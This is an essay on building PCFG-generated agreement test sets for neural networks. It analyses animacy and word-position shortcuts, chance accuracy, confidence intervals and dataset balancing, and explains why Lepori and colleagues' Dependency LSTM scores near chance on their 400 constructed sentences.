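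Removing implausible sentences, however, can bring back the shortcut the test was built to exclude. A designer who found *The fern hates the singer* too silly might delete half of the sentences with an inanimate subject and an animate object. Animacy would then indicate the right noun in two thirds of the remaining sentences that have one animate and one inanimate noun.

A PCFG's rules can also introduce this flaw. Kim and Linzen's grammar divides verbs into types, and some verbs, such as *smile*, only take animate subjects. This suits their test because the meaning of a sentence depends partly on the type of verb. But the same rule would bring back the animacy cue in an agreement test. Lepori and colleagues' sentences avoid word cues because the subject and object share the same noun symbols. Any rule that gave each role its own list of nouns would reintroduce them.

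### Is it a problem that the sentences are odd?

A network might fail on sentences about ferns that hate singers simply because they are unlike anything in Wikipedia. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) make a related criticism of grammars written by hand. The researcher sets the frequencies of words and constructions, which makes it hard to imitate how verbs and nouns go together in real language. They instead extracted meanings from a corpus of natural English and used computational grammars to express them in 96 artificial languages.

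That is a good method for studying how models learn a language, but it would be the wrong one here, since natural combinations of verbs and nouns are the source of the shortcut. The sentences are also less odd in the masked-verb task, where *hates* is hidden. The input is *The fern MASK the singer*, and the missing verb could easily be *delights*. Many other inputs, such as *The teacher MASK the car*, are ordinary. Three of the four networks that Lepori and colleagues tested did well on the same sentences, so they can't be too strange for networks in general.

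The objection is stronger when the test compares the probabilities a language model gives to *hate* and *hates* after *The fern*. Both probabilities may be so low that incidental details of the training text determine which is higher.

### Choosing the numbers

S becomes singular or plural with equal probability, so a model that always answers SINGULAR should score about 50%. In a sample of 400, the number of singular sentences would typically be within ten or so of 200. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) uses a stricter method. Its items come in two versions, such as *The farmer near the clerks knows* and *The farmers near the clerk know*, and a model has to choose the right verb in both to get credit. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of such items. A model that always prefers the same form gets only one version right, so it never gets credit.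 Such items are easy to generate with a PCFG, because the program only has to swap *sg* and *pl* throughout a derivation. This turns *The fern near the sad teachers hates the singer* into *The ferns near the sad teacher hate the singers*.

The object's grammatical number matters just as much in the masked-verb form, where any link between it and the subject's number would help give away the answer. The rules for VP-sg avoid this by making singular and plural objects equally likely, but in the rules for VP-pl, as Lepori and colleagues print them, both alternatives have a plural object.

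If the printed rule were right, a plural subject could never have a singular object. In a sentence with two nouns, a singular noun in either position would then guarantee a singular verb, and a model could get every such sentence right without knowing which noun is the subject. The rule is almost certainly misprinted, and its second alternative should have a singular object. Lepori and colleagues state that the nouns in a two-noun sentence agree in number 50% of the time, which is true only if the two numbers are independent. Under the printed rule, they would agree 75% of the time. One wrong letter like this in a grammar could spoil a test even though every sentence in it remained grammatical.

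Nouns in prepositional phrases are also singular or plural with equal probability, so a single noun between subject and verb is an attractor half the time. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, deliberately did the opposite in a grammar for training data, giving all the nouns in a sentence the same number. Agreeing with the subject, the nearest noun or the first noun therefore produces the same verb in every training sentence, and only the test sentences distinguish these three rules.

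### Choosing the words

In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank from most to least common. A grammar writer can make word frequencies follow this law or make all words equally likely.

Kim and Linzen chose Zipfian frequencies within each class of nouns and verbs. They wanted at least the most common words to appear in every construction that allows them. With 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs, equal frequencies would have left many words missing from some constructions. This reason doesn't apply to Lepori and colleagues' grammar, which has one basic construction and 17 nouns. If all the nouns are equally likely, each should occur about 54 times in 400 sentences. Under Zipf's law, the most common noun would make up 29% of all noun occurrences,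 and the score would depend heavily on how well the network handles that one word.

Unequal frequencies would not, however, bring back a word cue. If *teacher* were five times as common as *fern* in every position, a sentence with *teacher* as subject and *fern* as object would still be exactly as likely as the reverse. Trouble starts when the frequencies depend on the other words, as they do in Hobbs and McCoy's training data. Their program picks one of 40 verbs at random and then picks the subject with a probability proportional to

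1/r^α,

where r is the noun's rank for that particular verb. With α = 0, all the nouns available to a verb are equally likely. As α rises, *singer* increasingly often appears as the subject of *sings*. Each noun has the top rank for one verb, the second rank for another and so on, so that all 40 are equally common as subjects overall. A count of the words would therefore show nothing unusual, yet a noun and a verb that often go together would reveal the subject. Hobbs and McCoy wanted this cue, because they were studying whether it helps networks learn agreement.

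Some evidence suggests that the frequencies make little difference when a PCFG serves as training data. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the same grammar rules with either equal or Zipfian frequencies, and then on Chinese, Dutch and English text. The models learned to predict the natural text equally well with either distribution. The experiment wasn't about testing, though, so it gives no reason to prefer one distribution for a test set.

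Test words should also be familiar to the model, because otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that the model lacked information about whether the noun was plural. Lepori and colleagues gave their networks pretrained GloVe word vectors, built from Wikipedia and news text, and kept the vectors fixed during training. A network could therefore handle *fern* even if the word was missing from its 81,300 training sentences, provided the vector encoded the noun's number.

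Real words in random roles are also a more direct test of whether a model relies on animacy than invented nouns are. The model can use the animacy of *fern* and *teacher*, which misleads it half the time, but an invented noun gives it no such cue. A model that guesses from animacy would still score the same on both kinds of test set.

The most awkward words in this grammar are those that can be both nouns and verbs, such as *plant, bear, cloud, doctor, nurse* and *chair*. *Plants* is plural as a noun but singular as a verb, and GloVe has only one vector per spelling to cover both uses. A network that misjudged the number of *plants* for this reason would lose points for an error unrelated to finding the subject. Nouns like *teacher* and *singer* avoid the problem.

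Ambiguous verbs don't affect the test when the mask hides them, but they could distort its language-model form. After *The plant*, a model might well give *leaves* a high probability because it is predicting the noun phrase *the plant leaves*. The tester would count this as a correct singular verb. *Bites*, *shoots* and *kicks* could be misread in the same way. Hobbs and McCoy avoided these problems by training networks from scratch and treating each word form as an indivisible unit. Some of their nouns and verbs look alike, such as *orator* and *orates*, but their networks couldn't detect the resemblance. Testers can't use this method on a model that has already learned from natural text.

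The only determiner in both grammars is *the*, which can precede singular or plural nouns. If the grammars used *a* or *these*, a model could infer a noun's number from the determiner without recognizing the noun.

### Making sure that sentences end

The rules for NP are recursive, since an NP can contain another NP. This gives the sentences some variety, but it also creates a risk that the program never finishes. *P(Expression|Grammar)* (2022) shows the danger with a grammar of two rules. S becomes S S with probability p, or the word *x* with probability 1 − p. When p is above 1/2, each S produces more than one new S on average, and some derivations go on forever. With p = 0.6, a third of them do. (The probability t that a derivation ends has to satisfy t = 0.4 + 0.6t², and the smaller solution is 2/3.)

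Taylor Booth and Richard Thompson published the general test in 1973. As *Precise n-gram Probabilities from Stochastic Context-free Grammars* explains, the test uses a matrix of the average number of symbols of each type produced by expanding each symbol once. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1, every derivation ends with probability 1, and if it is above 1, some derivations may not. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a grammar "tight" if its derivations end with probability 1.

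For Lepori and colleagues' grammar the calculation takes one line, because only noun phrases can contain themselves. Adding an adjective leaves one NP still to expand. Adding a prepositional phrase leaves two, the original and the one after the preposition. A bare noun leaves none. The average number of new noun phrases per expansion is

0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3.

This is well below 1, so the sentences are short. They contain about 2.3 nouns on average, and 79% have only two. Fewer than 3% should have one prepositional phrase inside another, as in *the fern near the car by the teachers*.

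NP is the only symbol in the grammar whose rules have unequal probabilities, probably to keep the average sentence length finite. If its three rules had been equally likely, the average in the formula would have been 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, exactly on the boundary. Each derivation would still have ended eventually, but the average sentence length would have been infinite.

A designer can also forbid nesting beyond some depth. Kim and Linzen limited their training sentences to two levels of nesting and used three to twelve levels in one of their tests. Even two levels allow ambiguous phrases such as *the fern near the car by the teachers*, in which either the fern or the car could be by the teachers. The verb agrees with *fern* on either reading, so this ambiguity can't make an answer wrong. The same is true of *the sad fern near the teachers*, which the grammar can produce in two ways, by adding either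 the adjective or the prepositional phrase first.

### How many sentences have a prepositional phrase?

Prepositional phrases matter because they are the only way in this grammar to get a noun between the subject and the verb. Let q be the probability that a noun phrase contains at least one. The rule NP → NP PP adds one immediately, with probability 0.1. With probability 0.1 the phrase gets an adjective instead, after which the chance is q again. So

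q = 0.1 + 0.1q, which gives q = 1/9, or about 11%.

A sentence has two main noun phrases, the subject and the object. The probability that at least one of them contains a prepositional phrase is

1 − (8/9)² = 17/81, or about 21%.

Lepori and colleagues say that about a third of the sentences contain prepositional phrases, but the printed probabilities imply 21%. Chance can't explain the difference, because a third of 400 sentences is 133, about six standard deviations above the expected 84. The most likely explanation may be that they counted phrases instead of sentences. Some sentences have several prepositional phrases, so the grammar produces an average of 0.29 per sentence. They also report about a third for their augmentation set, a second set of generated sentences used for further training, where the average is 0.35 phrases per sentence but only 24% of sentences have at least one.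 The printed probabilities could also be slightly wrong. The code and data are public, so counting the phrases in the actual 400 sentences would settle the matter.

The grammar removes the word cues but leaves the position cues largely intact. If the stated probabilities are right, only one subject in nine has a noun between it and the verb, or about 44 sentences. If instead a third of sentences have a prepositional phrase, there would be about 73 such subjects, or 18%. Either way, a model that agrees with the nearest noun before the verb would be right on the great majority of the test, and one that agrees with the first noun would always be right, because every sentence starts with its subject.

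Another rule could produce sentences in which the first-noun shortcut fails. Hobbs and McCoy's templates allow a prepositional phrase before the subject, as in *by the dancer the singer sings*. With this option added, S would produce sentences like *Near the teachers the fern hates the singer*, where the first noun is plural and the verb is singular. A higher probability for NP → NP PP would similarly produce more sentences in which the nearest-noun shortcut can fail. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3, and lowering the probability of a bare noun to 0.6, would put a prepositional phrase in a third of the subjects. Each expansion would then add an average of 0.7 new noun phrases, which is low enough for the sentences to end.

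## Working out what each shortcut would score on the constructed set

To interpret a network's score on the 400 sentences, we need to know what it could score without finding the subject. A network that ignores word order could score about 75%, even though there are only two possible answers. A network that goes by the position of the nouns could score somewhere between 91% and 100%. Lepori and colleagues report the 75% figure. The 91% and 100% figures were calculated from their published grammar, with an apparent misprint corrected, and not measured on their actual sentences.

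### Why chance is about 75%

An order-blind guesser knows the number of each noun but not which comes first. In this grammar's two-noun sentences, the nouns have the same number half the time, and the guesser gets all of those right. When the numbers differ, either noun is equally likely to be the subject, so it is right half the time:

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Lepori and colleagues make this argument in a footnote, but the caption of their bar chart puts chance at 50%. That is correct for a network that always answers SINGULAR. A network that can tell plural nouns from singular ones but can't identify the subject scores 75%, which someone who looked only at the chart could easily mistake for a half-learned agreement rule.

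About 16% of the grammar's sentences have a third noun, in a prepositional phrase. All three nouns have the same number a quarter of the time. Otherwise they split two against one, and the best an order-blind guesser can do is to go with the majority. The subject is equally likely to be any of the three nouns, so it belongs to the majority two times out of three:

accuracy = 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4.

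The majority guesser again scores 75%. A simpler guesser, which picks one noun at random and copies its number, scores only 67% here. The majority guesser drops to about 69% on sentences with four or five nouns, but these are only about 5% of the set. Over the whole grammar, the majority guesser should score 74.6% and the random picker 73%. A guesser that can also tell which nouns belong to prepositional phrases can ignore them, so it has two candidates in every sentence and scores exactly 75%.

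Chance also depends on the scoring rule. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* uses a stricter rule that requires the right verb in both the singular and the plural version of an item, so chance is 25%. The paper gives 50% for a model that ignores the context, but this seems to be a mistake, since such a model gets one version of each item wrong and so never scores. If Lepori and colleagues had used this rule on two-noun sentences, an order-blind guesser that tossed a separate coin for each version would have scored 62.5% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25).

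### Bringing chance down to 50%

A tester who wants chance accuracy to be 50% can keep only the sentences whose subject and object differ in number. Swapping the two nouns then gives an equally likely sentence with the same words and the opposite answer. For example, the correct answer is plural for *The teachers MASK the fern* and singular for *The fern MASK the teachers*. A guesser that can't tell the two sentences apart gives both the same answer, so it gets one of them right. This still holds when prepositional phrases add extra nouns, because the subject and object can still be swapped.

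The condition for keeping a sentence has to be about the subject and the object. If we keep every sentence whose nouns are not all alike, the majority guesser still gets two thirds of the three-noun sentences right.

This selection would keep only about 200 of the 400 sentences. It's easier to change the grammar so that singular verbs always take plural objects and plural verbs take singular ones. This links the object's number to the subject's, but a guesser that can't identify the object can't use the link. The same change would be a bad idea in training data, where a network could learn to answer with the opposite of the last noun's number.

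### What the position shortcuts score

Since every sentence starts with its subject, a network that agrees with the first noun scores 100%.

Agreeing with the nearest noun before the verb fails only when that noun is an attractor. By the published probabilities, one subject in nine contains a prepositional phrase, and its last noun is an attractor half the time. So

accuracy = 1 − 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%.

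Lepori and colleagues state that a third of the sentences contain a prepositional phrase. If so, about 18% of subjects have one (1 − √(2/3)), and the nearest-noun shortcut scores about 91%.

| Rule | All sentences | Subject and object differ in number | Last noun before the verb is an attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always SINGULAR | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Number of most nouns | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Nearest noun before the verb | 94% (or 91%) | 94% (or 91%) | 0% |
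| First noun | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True subject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the grammar so that subject and object always differ removes the word cues but not the position cues. A network that scores 95% may have learned agreement and make occasional errors, or it may be copying the number of the first noun or the nearest one. A high score on this set is therefore good evidence against reliance on animacy but very weak evidence against reliance on position.

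Other constructed sets have the same gap. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that in BLiMP's tests of whether words like *himself* and *themselves* match their noun, each sentence has only one noun that could be the match. Both position shortcuts therefore get these tests right.

A constructed set can detect both position shortcuts. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, wrote templates for about 350,000 sentence pairs. In sentences like *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, the first noun gives the wrong verb form and the nearest noun gives the right one, while in *The farmer near the parents smiles* the first noun gives the right form and the nearest gives the wrong one. They generated every combination of singular and plural nouns, so each position shortcut should score 100% on one of these constructions and 50% on the other. Their LSTM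 language model got 99% on the first construction, which rules out the first-noun shortcut but not the nearest-noun shortcut. Ruling out both requires the results on both constructions.

Marvin and Linzen, by contrast, avoided implausible combinations such as *the apple laughs* by using separate templates for animate and inanimate subjects. Most of their sentences have only animate nouns, so animacy doesn't distinguish one noun from another, but one variant has sentences like *The movies that the author likes are good*. A model that has learned that authors like movies, and not the reverse, can use this to help match each noun to its verb.

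### How precise is a score on 400 sentences?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. For most benchmarks the pool is imaginary, but for a PCFG it is real: it consists of all the sentences that the grammar can produce. When every answer is right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

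SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At 75% on 400 sentences the standard error is 2.2 points, so the interval is about ±4 points. A network that really was guessing would usually score between 71% and 79%, and there is no point in explaining why one such network got 73% and another 77%.

The interval is wider for the most important measure, how often the network picks the right noun when the nouns differ in number. If the network gets all the other sentences right, each point on the overall score corresponds to two points on this measure, so ±4.2 becomes ±8.5. Scoring the 200 or so informative sentences separately narrows the interval to about ±7, and a new set of 400 informative sentences would narrow it to ±5.

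The test is much less precise for the nearest-noun shortcut because, by the published probabilities, only about 22 of the 400 sentences have an attractor right before the verb. A score of 50% on those sentences would have an interval of roughly ±21 points.

A grammar makes this easy to fix by generating more sentences. About 7,200 would give an interval of ±1 point around a score of 75%. The simplest sentence type has only 1,156 different inputs, so a tester could run all of them and have no sampling error for that type. But more sentences do not add more nouns. If a network misjudges the number of *plants*, it will get many sentences containing that word wrong. The formula does not account for this, which matters if the claim is about English nouns in general and not just these 17. Miller recommends a correction for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions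 about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Why more training runs don't solve this

Lepori and colleagues trained each network three times, from different random starting weights, and averaged the scores. This reduces the effect of chance differences in training, but all three runs are scored on the same 400 sentences. If these happen to be a little easier than the grammar's usual sentences, every run's score will tend to be higher.

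Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of error for a model that attempts N problems R times each:

variance of the score = (σ² + w/R) / N.

Here σ² measures how much the problems differ in difficulty, and w measures how much results on the same problem vary between attempts. Increasing R shrinks only the second term. They gave 16 language models 99 programming problems, five times each, and found that treating each model's 495 results as independent made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems.

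Three networks and 400 sentences give 1,200 answers, and treating these as independent would wrongly produce an interval of ±2.5 points. If the three networks made identical errors, the correct figure would still be ±4.2. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that varying the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, does not measure the error that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging the three runs therefore helps more in comparing two networks on the same questions than in deciding whether either scores above 75%, because a hard question is usually hard for both networks and much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. In such comparisons, Wang found that the noise from the models' varying answers was typically larger than the noise from the questions.

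Retraining also adds an error that Zhou and colleagues' formula omits, since a whole run can turn out well or badly. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) deals with this by resampling the runs and the test items together. A program repeatedly draws a random set of runs and a random set of items, with repeats allowed in both, and computes the average score each time. The spread of these averages reflects the uncertainty from both the runs and the items. With three runs, only ten different sets are possible, so the result would be crude. *The MultiBERTs* uses 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random seeds.

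A stable score can mislead, because networks with the same accuracy can evidently differ a lot in how far they use a shortcut. Systems built on those 25 versions to work out whom a pronoun refers to all had an accuracy of about 63%. But the correlation between their gender bias for each occupation and the real share of men and women in it ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

### Scoring each kind of sentence separately

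An average can also hide a change of shortcut within a single network. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of four kinds of sentence, and compare a model that always chooses *is* with one that follows the nearest noun:

| Start of sentence | Always *is* | Nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes | right | wrong |
| The athletes near the bike | wrong | wrong |
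| The athletes near the bikes | wrong | right |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A model could switch completely from one rule to the other without changing its average score. Michaelov and Arnett found something close to this when they followed Pythia models through training. The models' average score barely moved while they went from preferring the more frequent verb form to preferring the form that agrees with the nearest noun.

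Two further details support their reading. The early preferences favored the verb forms that are more common in the training text, where *is* occurs about 2.1 billion times and *are* 0.8 billion, while *know* is nearly twelve times as common as *knows*. The preferences were also weakest for *stimulate*, which is only about twice as common as *stimulates*, the smallest ratio of any verb in the study.

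The other is that the nearest-noun phase generally came later for verbs like *admires*, which the models process as two pieces. To link the second piece to the noun, a model has to look back two places instead of one. The delay fits Michaelov and Arnett's suggestion that the models first learn the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer strings.

It is useful to divide Lepori and colleagues' set by whether the subject, the object and, where there is one, the last noun before the verb are singular or plural. An order-blind guesser does badly when the subject and object differ in number, and a nearest-noun guesser does badly when the last noun before the verb is an attractor. Scores on sentences whose nouns all match are also worth reporting, because a model might treat several nouns as a sign of a plural verb, as Marvin and Linzen point out. That works for *the farmer and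 the parent* but not for *the farmer near the parent*. Errors on singular sentences with no plural nouns would expose this shortcut.

### Does balancing ever end?

Removing one cue may simply leave a network to find another. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a strict view of which cues have to go. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the answer. *Amazing* is commoner in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones, but a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone. With two possible answers, the condition is

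P(answer | word) = 0.5 for every word,

and they call tasks that satisfy it competency problems.

Lepori and colleagues' set fails this condition. When *teachers* occurs in a two-noun sentence, it is the subject half the time, and the answer is PLURAL. The rest of the time it is the object, and the answer is equally likely to be SINGULAR or PLURAL. So the answer is PLURAL in 75% of these sentences, which matches the order-blind guesser's score. Gardner and colleagues' statistical test for such cues would probably miss this one in so small a set. Each noun form occurs about 27 times, so the test statistic should be around 2.3, below the strict threshold of about 3.4 that they would use for 34 noun forms. Selecting the sentences whose subject and object differ in number satisfies the condition exactly.

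Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is not enough. They give a toy training set in which *very good* and *not bad* are positive and *very bad* and *not good* are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative examples, yet a model can memorize the four pairs without learning what *not* does. Balancing pairs as well would still leave shortcuts in longer combinations, until balancing every combination left the model nothing to learn. They doubt anyone can find a point in between, and describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter out easy examples and larger models then solve the rest. On HellaSWAG, a filtered commonsense test, scores rose from 47% to 93%. They also think many of these correlations are worth learning, because people too rely on what is usually true when a text leaves something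 out.

This argument is strong for training data but much weaker for tests. Models don't need to learn anything from a test set, and a model that has picked up the animacy cue from English has learned something true about English. But a test needs an answer key, and balancing it for every feature, including word order, would require labeling the same sentence both singular and plural.

For agreement, there is also a natural place to stop. When the subject and object differ in number, swapping the two nouns changes the answer but not the words, so only word order predicts the answer, and no unordered collection of words of any size can. This is, at least for word cues, the middle point whose existence Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt. It exists because English marks the subject by its position, but the position cues still have to be dealt with.

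Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that even a small PCFG for restaurant reviews makes every word uninformative only if several probabilities balance exactly. For example, positive and negative reviews would have to use negation equally often, and in exactly half of all cases. Larger grammars need more such coincidences, so almost any realistic dataset will violate Gardner and colleagues' condition. Eisenstein offers a better test of which cues matter: how changing a word affects the answer. Replacing *pizza* with *movie* usually doesn't change a review's sentiment, but replacing *amazing* with *greasy* does.

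In the agreement task, replacing the subject *teacher* with *fern* never changes the correct answer, but replacing it with *teachers* always does. A designer should therefore make animacy uninformative, but noun number has to stay relevant. The 75% correlation between *teachers* and PLURAL comes from the sentences in which *teachers* is the subject, so it isn't a flaw in the grammar, though it raises the chance level. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that features that affect the answer without settling it alone are the more common kind in language tasks.

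A test set can therefore contain correlations, as long as it includes sentences on which the agreement rule and a specific shortcut give different answers. Random nouns are enough to test whether the network picks the likelier subject. To test whether it copies the first noun, the set needs sentences with another noun before the subject, and random nouns don't help. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the shortcut first. Lepori and colleagues designed their sentences to defeat the animacy cue, but the first-noun shortcut still gets every sentence right.

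## Reading the scores: why one network fell to chance and another did not

Lepori and colleagues tested four networks on their 400 sentences. Three scored between 96.0% and 97.6%. The fourth scored 73.8%, about what guessing without regard to word order would achieve. All four were trained on the same sentences with the same word vectors, and they performed similarly on ordinary Wikipedia text. They differ in how they combine the words of a sentence, which explains most of the difference in scores.

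### Four ways of combining words

Linguists describe sentence structure in two main ways. A constituency tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, so that *The players MASK the ball* becomes

((the players) (MASK (the ball))).

A dependency tree has no phrases. It links each word directly to its head, so *players* and *ball* both hang from the masked verb, and each *the* hangs from its noun. The four networks cover every combination of the two:

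| Network | Gets phrases | Gets heads |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | no | no |
| Constituency LSTM | yes | no |
| Dependency LSTM | no | yes |
| Head-lexicalized LSTM | yes | yes |

The BiLSTM (bidirectional LSTM) consists of two LSTMs, one reading left to right and the other right to left. A final layer converts their vectors at the masked verb into a number between 0 and 1, which determines whether the prediction is SINGULAR or PLURAL. The words before the verb and the words after it reach this layer in separate vectors, so nouns on opposite sides of the verb, such as *players* and *ball*, are easy to tell apart. Telling *keys* from *cabinet* in *the keys to the cabinet* is harder, because both nouns end up in the same vector.

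The tree networks come from *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Tai, Socher and Manning, 2015). These networks start from the words at the bottom of the tree and compute a vector for each node from the vectors of its children. The final layer uses only the vector at the top.

In the Dependency LSTM, each node stands for a word with vector x. Each of its children k has a hidden vector hₖ and a memory cell cₖ, which stores information for use further up. The network adds the children's hidden vectors and uses the sum, s, to compute the node's own cell c and hidden vector h:

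s = Σ hₖ

i = σ(Wx + Us + b)

fₖ = σ(W′x + U′hₖ + b′)

c = i ⊙ u + Σ fₖ ⊙ cₖ

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

The W, U and b terms are learned weights, σ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The input gate i controls how much new content u enters the cell, and the forget gate fₖ controls how much of child k's cell is kept. The output gate o and the content u depend on x and s in the same way as i, except that each has its own weights and u uses tanh instead of σ.

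The Constituency LSTM has two children at every node, and it doesn't add them together first. Its input gate is

i = σ(Wx + U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + b),

where U₁ applies to the left child and U₂ to the right. If the two were equal, the middle terms would become U(h₁ + h₂), the sum again. *Learning from Non-Binary Constituency Trees via Tensor Decomposition* (2020) describes the summing network in just this way, as the ordered one with the same weights for every child position. Only the leaves of the constituency tree receive word vectors. At every other node x is zero.

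The forget gates of the Constituency LSTM depend on both children, so one child can affect how much of the other's information passes through. This is useful for handling attractors. In *near the teachers*, for example, the left child *near* could close the gate on *the teachers*, which would keep the plural number of that phrase from reaching the rest of the sentence.

The head-lexicalized LSTM has the same equations as the Constituency LSTM, but every phrase also gets the vector of its head word as x. At the node for *the bakers near the table*, the network receives the vector for *bakers* directly, so it hardly has to work out which noun is the head.

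### What gets lost in the sum

In *The players MASK the ball*, the masked verb is the top node of the dependency tree and its children are *players* and *ball*, so

s = h(players) + h(ball).

In *The ball MASK the players* the same two vectors appear in reverse order, so their sum is the same. The memory cell also adds up its children, and each child's forget gate depends only on the head and that child. The Dependency LSTM therefore computes exactly the same output for both sentences and must get one right and the other wrong, because one needs PLURAL and the other SINGULAR.

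Adjectives and prepositional phrases don't help the network, because they move with their nouns when the subject and object change places. As long as the parser builds correct trees, no training can raise this network's long-run score above the order-blind guesser's 75%.

The equations allow a forget gate that opens for animate nouns and closes for others, but they rule out one that opens for the noun on the left. With an animacy gate, the number of *players* would reach the top of the tree and the number of *ball* would not, so the network would answer correctly. With *The fern MASK the teachers*, it would pass on the number of *teachers* and be wrong. Nobody has shown that the trained gates work this way.

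Tai and colleagues introduced their networks by pointing out that order-insensitive models can't distinguish "cats climb trees" from "trees climb cats", but their dependency version can't either. They chose the sum because it works for a head with any number of dependents. Losing the order is harmless for many purposes. When they sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, the dependency version got 48.4% right, against 46.4% for an ordinary LSTM and 51.0% for the constituency version.

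The Constituency LSTM has two ways to avoid the problem. It has separate weights for left and right. It also combines *ball* with the verb first and adds *players* only at the top, so ((the players) (MASK (the ball))) is a different tree from ((the ball) (MASK (the players))) even if left and right are ignored.

### The results

Lepori and colleagues took the corpus of Linzen and colleagues, parsed it automatically and discarded singular sentences until the two labels were equally common. That left about 903,000 sentences. They trained on 81,300 of these. The scores are averages of three runs:

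| Test set | BiLSTM | Dependency | Constituency | Head-lexicalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, no attractors | 96.4% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Wikipedia, any attractors | 70.8% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| One attractor | 74.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Two | 59.7% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Three | 48.4% | 87.6% | 83.7% | 77.0% |
| Four | 41.0% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 73.1% |
| The 400 generated sentences | 96.0% | 73.8% | 97.6% | 97.3% |

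On the Wikipedia sentences with attractors, the Dependency LSTM is the best of the four networks and the BiLSTM is easily the worst. On the constructed sentences, the Dependency LSTM is last by more than 20 points, and the BiLSTM is nearly as good as the other two. An ordinary test would have shown neither weakness, since all four networks would score between roughly 95% and 97% on the corpus's usual mix of sentences. About 6% of those sentences seem to have attractors, judging by the sizes of the test sets.

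Each network does badly on the distinction that its input makes hard. The BiLSTM separates the nouns before the verb from those after it, but its input doesn't mark which of several nouns before the verb is the head. The Dependency LSTM has the opposite problem, because its tree separates the head from the nouns below it but puts the subject and the object on the same level. In one of Lepori and colleagues' examples, "Algorithmic problems such as type checking and type inference are more difficult", *problems* is one step from the verb in the tree. The four attractors (*type* occurs twice) are all below *problems*, so they can influence the verb only through it. That is probably why going from one attractor to four lowers the Dependency LSTM's score by five points and the BiLSTM's by 34.

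The attractor test can't expose this confusion well, because attractors come before the verb and objects come after it. The only hint of it in the Wikipedia results is that the Dependency LSTM has the lowest score on sentences without attractors, many of which still have an object.

The network can't use word order, but it got 95.5% of the Wikipedia sentences right, in part because some of them can be solved without it. Some verbs have no object, which leaves only one candidate. Pronouns such as *he* and *him* show their role by their form. When the subject and object have the same number, either gives the right answer. For the rest, the network must rely on other properties of the words and phrases, such as animacy. Lepori and colleagues conclude that its accuracy on natural text comes partly from lexical shortcuts, and "partly" seems right. Estimating how large a part would require its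 score on Wikipedia sentences whose subject and object are both nouns and differ in number, which they don't report.

The BiLSTM's 41.0% with four attractors is surprisingly low, since the much smaller LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained got 82.4% of such sentences right. Lepori and colleagues suggest several reasons: they had only two thirds as many training sentences, their balanced labels removed the benefit of favoring SINGULAR, and the words after the verb may have offered new shortcuts. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes, so the result for this BiLSTM and its training doesn't establish how LSTMs perform in general.

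The head-lexicalized network's scores are also puzzling. It receives strictly more information than the Constituency LSTM but does worse on sentences with attractors, by nearly eight points when there are four. Lepori and colleagues suspect that natural text contains too few sentences from which the network could learn to use the heads.

### What the BiLSTM's 96.0% is worth

If the published probabilities are right, the BiLSTM's 96.0% is compatible with a network that always follows the nearest noun. The BiLSTM made 16 errors in 400 sentences. Under those probabilities, the nearest-noun rule would make 22 on average (a score of about 94%), and anything from 13 to 31 would be unremarkable. But if the grammar actually puts prepositional phrases in a third of its sentences, the rule would make about 37 errors (about 91%), and 16 would be too few to explain by luck.

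The Wikipedia results are more informative here. The nearest-noun shortcut fails whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor, yet the BiLSTM got 74.6% right with one attractor. It evidently does something better than follow the shortcut, though not reliably. If it did as well on the constructed sentences as on Wikipedia (96.4% without an attractor and 74.6% with one), it would score about 95%. Its high score on the constructed set is therefore not evidence that it copes with attractors, or that it can do more than it did on Wikipedia.

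The BiLSTM's score of 96.0% shows that it can tell a subject from an object when animacy doesn't help. A guesser that ignored word order would score more than 20 points lower. This fits Lepori and colleagues' interpretation that the BiLSTM and the two constituency networks depend less on word co-occurrence.

The Constituency LSTM scored 97.6% on the constructed set and between 80.8% and 87.1% on Wikipedia sentences with several attractors. The first-noun shortcut would score 100% and about 80% on the same tests. The network may well have learned to follow the head of the subject, but a preference for the first noun could produce similar scores.

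### Four explanations of a chance score

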